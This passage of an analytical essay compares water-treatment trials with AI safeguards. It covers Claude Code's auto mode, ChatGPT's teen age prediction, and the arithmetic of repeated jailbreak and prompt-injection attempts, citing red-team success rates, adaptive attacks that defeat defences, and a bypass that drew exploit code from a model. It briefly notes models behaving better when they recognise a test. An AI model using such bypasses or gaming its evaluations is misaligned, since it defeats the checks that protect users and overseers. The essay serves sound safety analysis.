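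Earlier blinded trials of household treatment had found almost no effect, but this result makes it harder to attribute all the benefit of clean water to biased reporting. About three quarters of respondents guessed that their device added vitamins, and among them the fall in diarrhoea was, if anything, larger (a ratio of 0.66).

The benefit varied by site. Diarrhoea fell by 36% in Dhaka, where 87% of taps had contained *E. coli* at the start. In Tongi, where half of taps had contained it, diarrhoea fell by only 7%, with a confidence interval from a 27% fall to an 18% rise. Pickering and colleagues suggest that automatic chlorination helps most where water travels far through pipes that are often empty and picks up germs on the way.

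Only 45% of the water stored in the Dhaka trial's homes contained chlorine, a far lower share than in WASH Benefits Bangladesh, which relied on frequent home visits and found no clear fall in diarrhoea. But chlorine that has faded by the time a fieldworker arrives may already have killed the germs. *E. coli* was present in 36% of stored samples in the chlorine group, compared with 63% in the vitamin group. The device also treated water for everyone at the tap, including neighbours whose illnesses could otherwise have spread. The two trials suggest that automatic treatment can work without a very intensive household programme, but their estimates overlap, so they can't show that it protects children better than such a programme does.

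Lowe and colleagues tried a similar system in rural India, where the government has brought piped water to most homes. They chose 10 of 20 villages in Odisha at random and installed devices that dissolve chlorine tablets into the water on its way to the village tank. Over the whole study, 51% of tap samples contained chlorine, and in the six weeks after the team raised the target dose, 78% did. Over the year, 16% of tap samples in these villages contained *E. coli*, compared with 67% in the other 10. The treated villages had started with cleaner taps, but the adjusted reduction was still 70% in tap water and 47% in stored water. The study did not measure illness, and one of its aims was to find out whether a larger trial could do so.

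| Programme | What the household does | Use | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tablets, Karachi | Adds a tablet to its water | Chlorine in 13% of samples (all groups with tablets) | Growth index 0.10 standard deviations higher |
| Free tablets and chart, with a neighbour who has a chart, Karachi | Adds a tablet and keeps the chart for six months | 41% more positive tests than with tablets alone | Growth index 0.16 standard deviations higher |
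| Dispenser, Kenya | Adds chlorine when collecting water | Over 50% of households after two years | No result in IPA's summary |
| Automatic chlorination, Dhaka and Tongi | Nothing | Chlorine in 83% of tap and 45% of stored samples | 23% less diarrhoea |
| Automatic chlorination, Odisha | Nothing | Chlorine in 51% of tap samples overall, 78% at the higher dose | Not measured |

The gap between Karachi and the automatic systems is partly due to the chlorine tests. The Dhaka team aimed for 0.2 to 0.5 parts per million of chlorine, and Karachi's test strips would have missed anything below 0.5.

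### What passive protection costs

Someone still has to do the work that households no longer do. In Odisha, staff of the charity Gram Vikas tested each village's water weekly and refilled the devices about every three weeks. When they came late, the whole village drank untreated water. The tablets cost between $0.004 and $0.04 per 1,000 litres, so treating the 64,000 litres an average village used each day took about $0.26 to $2.60 worth of tablets. Evaluations in Nepal and Ghana that also counted salaries and maintenance found costs of $0.06 to $0.09 per 1,000 litres.

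Some people also dislike the taste of chlorinated water. In Dhaka and Tongi, 72% of respondents in the chlorine group said their water tasted good, compared with 97% in the vitamin group, even though the chlorine dose was too low for most local people to notice. Owners or community leaders had nine of the 50 chlorine devices removed, mostly because of taste or smell, compared with one of the 50 vitamin devices.

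In Odisha, about 10% of respondents in the treated villages objected to the taste or smell of the chlorinated water, and some had trouble making a local dish of fermented rice. Pump operators switched the device off at least once in every treated village. One did so after a single household complained repeatedly, although most of the village wanted the chlorine. The operators weren't paid to look after the devices, so they had little reason to resist complaints. Automatic treatment therefore didn't eliminate disuse, and one person could now stop treatment for hundreds of people.

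Building protection into the default changes who is exposed. Suppose untreated water gives each child a 5.2% chance of a rotavirus infection per day, as in the earlier example with 0.1 viruses per litre. If one family in five never treats its water and the others always do, a fifth of the children are at risk. If a village device is off one day in five, every child is exposed on 73 days a year and has a 98% chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.948^73). The total number of infections may be similar, but the village device spreads the risk across all the children.

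But shared failures are easier to find. Chlorine levels at the nearest and farthest taps in a village differed little, so two tests could show whether hundreds of people had treated water. A programme that relies on households would have to visit many of them to learn as much. Lowe and colleagues recommend regular monitoring and some reward for operators. One possibility is to pay the water supplier according to the share of samples that contain chlorine.

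### A new default for Claude Code

When Claude Code asked for approval by default, users who were tired of the prompts had two main alternatives, according to Anthropic. They could set up a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage, but they had to configure it for each new task. Or they could turn off all the checks. Auto mode took less work than a sandbox and was safer than having no checks, but at first users had to turn it on themselves.

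Auto mode became the default for most subscribers on 14 August 2026, but it did not override settings that users or administrators had already chosen. People who had set a different default might see one message asking whether to switch, and anyone could change modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut. A week earlier, Anthropic had stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the check uses. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode for recent versions of Claude Code on every plan, with manual approval and the mode that bypasses checks still available.

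Many users had set broad rules that let nearly any program run without a prompt. Auto mode, the new default, ignores those rules, so the check also covers those commands. The rules apply again when a user switches to another mode.

As a rough estimate, if prompts cover three quarters of sessions and the rest have no checks, the prompts stop about 10% of dangerous commands, on the assumptions used earlier. If auto mode replaces the prompts and catches 89% of dangerous commands in those sessions, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, it stops 0.75 × 0.89, or 67%, of all dangerous commands. An earlier version caught 83% of real examples, which would lower the result to 62%. Most of the remaining risk would be in the sessions without checks. The new default may not have changed those, because people who had made bypassing the checks their own default kept that setting unless they agreed to switch.

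There seems to be no public measurement of the change's effect. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions predates the change, as does its finding that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes. That figure might partly reflect differences between users who chose auto mode and those who didn't.

The company also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In auto mode, none of the attacks worked on three Claude models. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with the checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test gives little evidence of how much protection the new default added.

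Employers can set the default for their staff. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that do this with auto mode, partly because reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when agents work for hours or in parallel. One of them, Garner Health, made it the default for all 550 employees. This can raise coverage as quickly as installing a device on a village tank.

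### Teen settings without a parent's help

OpenAI made a similar change for teenagers when it introduced parental controls in September 2025. Linking a teenager's account to a parent's automatically turned on extra limits on content such as violent role play and extreme dieting. OpenAI's *Nouveau : contrôles parentaux* (2025) explains that only the parent could turn these limits off and the company was building a system to apply them without a parent.

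That system arrived in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the age the user gave, when the account is active and how long it has existed. If the user seems to be under 18, or if the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teen settings. An adult can remove them by verifying their age through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a selfie or an identity document. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, predictions can change, so an account may move into the teen version after years of adult use.

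This removes several of the steps described earlier, but only for some protections. A teenager whose parents have never heard of the controls can now get the content limits, but alerts to a parent still require linked accounts.

OpenAI does not report the system's accuracy or its effect on harm. Even a mediocre system could reach many more teenagers than parents do. Suppose that among a million accounts, 50,000 belong to teenagers who said they were adults. If parents link 10% of those, 5,000 teenagers get the extra limits. A system that recognises 80% would protect 40,000. If it also mistook 3% of the adults for teenagers, it would put 28,500 adults in the teen version, and they would make up about two in five of the people it flagged. The tests by Common Sense Media can't show the real rates, because they used accounts registered to teenagers from the start.

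Applying the settings to every teenager will still do little if the settings themselves have little effect. In those tests, ChatGPT's replies included a source of help slightly less often after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens than before.

### Objections to safer defaults

A default can hide a risk that a prompt would have shown. Chlorinating water carries a small risk because chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products, some of which researchers have linked to cancer. Lowe and colleagues did not measure these by-products, but they argue that fear of them should not lead to weaker disinfection. A family that adds its own chlorine tablets can decide whether to accept this trade-off, but a family may not know about it if their tap water is already treated.

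With coding agents, users may stop noticing decisions that no safety check examines. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Some questions had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly chose which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, whereas chance would give about 50% with two equally attractive options. Auto mode looks for destructive or unauthorised actions, so it would not stop an agent from choosing a questionable method. But the trial also gives reason to doubt that people catch such choices even when they see them.

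Another objection is that automation removes the one person who might have spotted an unusual mistake. Anthropic's experiment suggests that careless reviewers add little to the check, but it used commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, so it couldn't show what happens when a command looks safe to software but the project's owner knows it would destroy something irreplaceable. A flaw in the check could also affect every user at once, as an empty chlorine device would, whereas a thousand inattentive programmers would miss different things.

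Hightower (2026), who writes about engineering with AI agents, points out that if a company's rules require a developer to approve each action, that control ends when the default changes, whether or not anyone has updated the rules. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for large organisations to give administrators time to review it, and they can still turn it off. But smaller teams had only a week's notice.

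Unwilling users may also leave. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults mistakenly placed in the teen version objected to giving more personal details to get out of it. Some of them, and some teenagers, may switch to a chatbot with fewer limits, though OpenAI has not published figures on this. In the water trials, few people switched sources to avoid chlorine. Households in Odisha were as likely to drink from their taps with chlorine as without it, and in Dhaka and Tongi fewer than 4% reported using another source. Switching is easier for chatbot users, who can open another chatbot in seconds, than for people who would have to give up a tap at home for a distant well. Claude Code's users have less reason to leave, since they can return to manual approval at any time.

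Even with auto mode available, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to systems that live services depend on, and suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. This seems sensible, because people review a few important requests better than hundreds of trivial ones. But users have to recognise the danger beforehand and change the setting, and many people skip optional steps. A team can instead write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before it uses a particular tool, such as one that changes the live database. The rule applies in every mode, so users don't have to remember to switch.

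## How far does the comparison with water treatment hold?

The comparison works best for accidents, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong files. Nobody is looking for the moment when the protection is off, so a check that covers half of the work can prevent about half of the accidents. Deliberate misuse widens the gap between test and use beyond that in the water trials because a person who wants to steal data or get help with a weapon, unlike a germ, can choose when, where and how often to test a safeguard. However, AI companies have advantages over a village programme, mainly in keeping records and making repairs, which can narrow the gap.

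### Attackers can try again

Suppose a safeguard misses 1% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that an attacker gets past it at least once in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

where p is the miss rate. For 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A developer who tried each request only once would have measured the same safeguard as 99% effective.

Brown and Clasen used the same formula to turn a daily risk of infection into a yearly one, so risk accumulates with repetition in both fields. But a family drinks about the same amount of water every day, while an attacker can make thousands of attempts, change the approach after each refusal, and pass a successful method on to people who then need only one attempt.

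The formula is a rough guide. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, warns that it may not fit attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. Suppose one request in ten gets through 10% of the time and the other nine never do. The average miss rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request, only about 10% of the requests will have got through at least once.

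Real results fall between these extremes. The table shows results from tests of hidden instructions, or prompt injection. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for two newer models come from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
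|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts multiplied the success rate by roughly 6 to 13. The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time with safeguards and 78.6% without them.

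Tests are especially misleading when they use a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that none of 12 defences withstood strong attackers who adapted to them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks failed up to half of the time against adaptive ones. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers tested the adaptive attacks only on 40 vulnerable cases.

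Protection outside the model may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A separate program that checked replies before users saw them let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the program only had to stop certain secrets from leaking, which is easier than recognising every kind of dangerous advice.

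Every prompt injection in the test of auto mode failed, but the attacks had not been adapted to the models tested. According to Anthropic, an outside company had developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker could develop attacks against the current model.

Developers are making AI models harder to attack. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards as the older one's. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a rise from minutes to several hours. That would discourage a casual user but probably not a criminal group. The institute has also found weaknesses in every system it has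 tested.

Even many failed attacks give limited reassurance. Before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get past the model's safeguards. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks and no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. If future attempts were like these, the success rate for a universal jailbreak would be at most about 3 in 100,000, but that limit might not hold for someone with a new method. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* acknowledges that the AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

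### One unprotected system can be enough

If nine families in ten treat their water, those nine get most of the benefit whatever the tenth does. Safeguards against misuse don't work this way, because an attacker can look for the cases they don't cover.

Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker's chance of getting dangerous help is 30% without a filter and 3% with one. Nine companies install the filter. An attacker who picks a company at random then has a 5.7% chance of success, which is the 81% reduction you get by multiplying coverage, adherence and efficacy, but one who picks the tenth company still has a 30% chance, the same as if no company had a filter. For deliberate misuse, having a safeguard on every capable system therefore matters more than how consistently the average user keeps one switched on.

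The example is extreme, since an unprotected model may be less capable and some attackers won't know which model is unprotected. But Bengio and colleagues report that developers' approaches to reducing risk differ widely, and that an effective technique does not ensure safety if some developers don't adopt it.

Soon after the release of Fable 5, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident, but if its tests were accurate, blocking this behaviour in Fable 5 alone did little to stop attackers from getting the same help from other models.

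### Single large harms

The harm measured in water treatment trials consists of many separate illnesses and deaths, so an average reduction summarizes the benefit well. Some AI harms could be single large events, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid, and an average reduction may not show whether a safety measure prevents them.

Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 small accidents a year, each costing $1,000, and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 billion. The small accidents and the disaster each add $1 million to the expected yearly cost. A safeguard that prevents 99% of the accidents but does nothing about the disaster cuts the number of incidents by almost 99% but the expected cost by only about half. In nearly every year, the company's records would show only the drop in accidents, so the gap between the safeguard's results in tests and its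 effect in use could be very wide without appearing in them.

This is a reason to limit what an AI system can do as well as filter its actions. Willison (2026) still advises against using AI systems where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed.

Counting jailbreaks can mislead in the same way, because the tasks they unlock can range from trivial to dangerous. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that scores each jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could discover the method.

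### Records and repairs

Measurement is easier for an AI company than for a water charity. Fieldworkers in Orissa visited once a month and could test only the water in the house that day. A company can record nearly every request. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, though it doesn't expect to prevent every one.

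Detection makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of leading the company to close the attacker's account. Without detection, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed, but with it, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is about 17%. The protection is weaker if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

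Companies can also repair a safeguard quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's findings, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Access resumed the next day. In Orissa, by comparison, the campaign to promote the tablets was not fully under way until the second quarter of the trial.

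Developers can also correct false alarms quickly. Fable 5's filters initially diverted most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut these biology blocks by about 85% within two months of the launch, while still barring riskier work such as some virology.

Suppose attackers find a new way past a filter every 60 days. If the company blocks each one after three days, the filter is open to attack 5% of the time, and if it takes 30 days, half of the time. These delays are counted from when an attacker finds the weakness, which may be long before the company hears of it. Even three days could be enough for an attacker to cause a single large harm.

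Records help only if the company can recognise an attack in them. Kovacs, of the news site SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic searched recent usage after a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and found no evidence that anyone had obtained dangerous content that way. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, but an attack disguised well enough to pass the filter might also escape such a search.

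### How openly released models lose this advantage

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer then has no record of what people do with their copies, and cannot recall the model or make people install a repair. Websites that host a dangerous version can remove it, which stops many casual users but not people who already have a copy. In the example of repair times, a weakness in a downloaded copy could go unrepaired indefinitely.

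Users can also remove the safeguards. Kale and colleagues explain that developers cannot moderate what people make with openly released image models, and that people can easily reverse the models' safety training. Offenders who produce sexual images of children run these models on their own computers and help one another get around safeguards.

Protection that a developer builds in before release is harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering harmful material out of the training data was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later, although filtering may also remove useful knowledge. Open release also has safety benefits, because more researchers can examine the model for flaws and users can keep sensitive data on their own devices.

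Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If the same is true of dangerous skills, a safeguard on a leading closed model may delay some kinds of misuse by months rather than prevent them. A delay still helps if others use it to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

### Tests that understate protection

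Laboratory tests can also make a safeguard look worse than it is, because the people who design the attacks are trying to make it fail. For example, auto mode had a 7% miss rate in Apollo Research's tests, but Anthropic cautioned that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

If the check missed 7% of malicious actions but only 2% of ordinary mistakes, and malicious actions made up 5% of all dangerous ones, it would miss 2.25% of dangerous actions overall. The true rate could still be 7% or higher. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real use, but the versions and the cases were different, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of test is harder.

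Grading errors can also exaggerate failures when a tester makes many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless replies as dangerous, and the tester counts the model as failing on a request if any of 100 replies gets that mark. A model that gave only harmless replies would appear to fail on 39% of requests (1 − 0.995^100).

Some bypasses are real but harmless. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably innocent, to reduce the chance that dangerous ones get through. A tester who gets an innocent request past the filter has found a fault but gained nothing dangerous. In the case Kovacs describes, Anthropic concluded that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

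These errors narrow or even reverse the gap, while models that behave better when they recognise a test widen it. A developer therefore can't assume that a laboratory score is always too high.

### Which lessons transfer?

Most of the reasoning about water also applies to accidents. A better filter does little for people who rarely switch it on, and a company needs records of use to understand why harm did or didn't fall. Both conclusions follow from simple arithmetic and do not depend on anything particular to water.

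The numbers from water treatment do not apply to AI. The share of Bolivian families who used solar disinfection does not predict how many parents will link a ChatGPT account, and the steep losses in Brown and Clasen's model depend on how germs cause infection. The success of automatic chlorination is a good reason to try safer defaults in AI, but companies still have to measure whether those defaults reduce harm.

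Assessing protection against deliberate misuse requires evidence that water trials cannot supply. The AI Security Institute has begun to measure how long skilled attackers take to get past safeguards. Companies could also report how long each known bypass worked before they blocked it. Researchers would also have to check whether an attacker could have got the same help from another system, including an openly released one, as Anthropic did with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.
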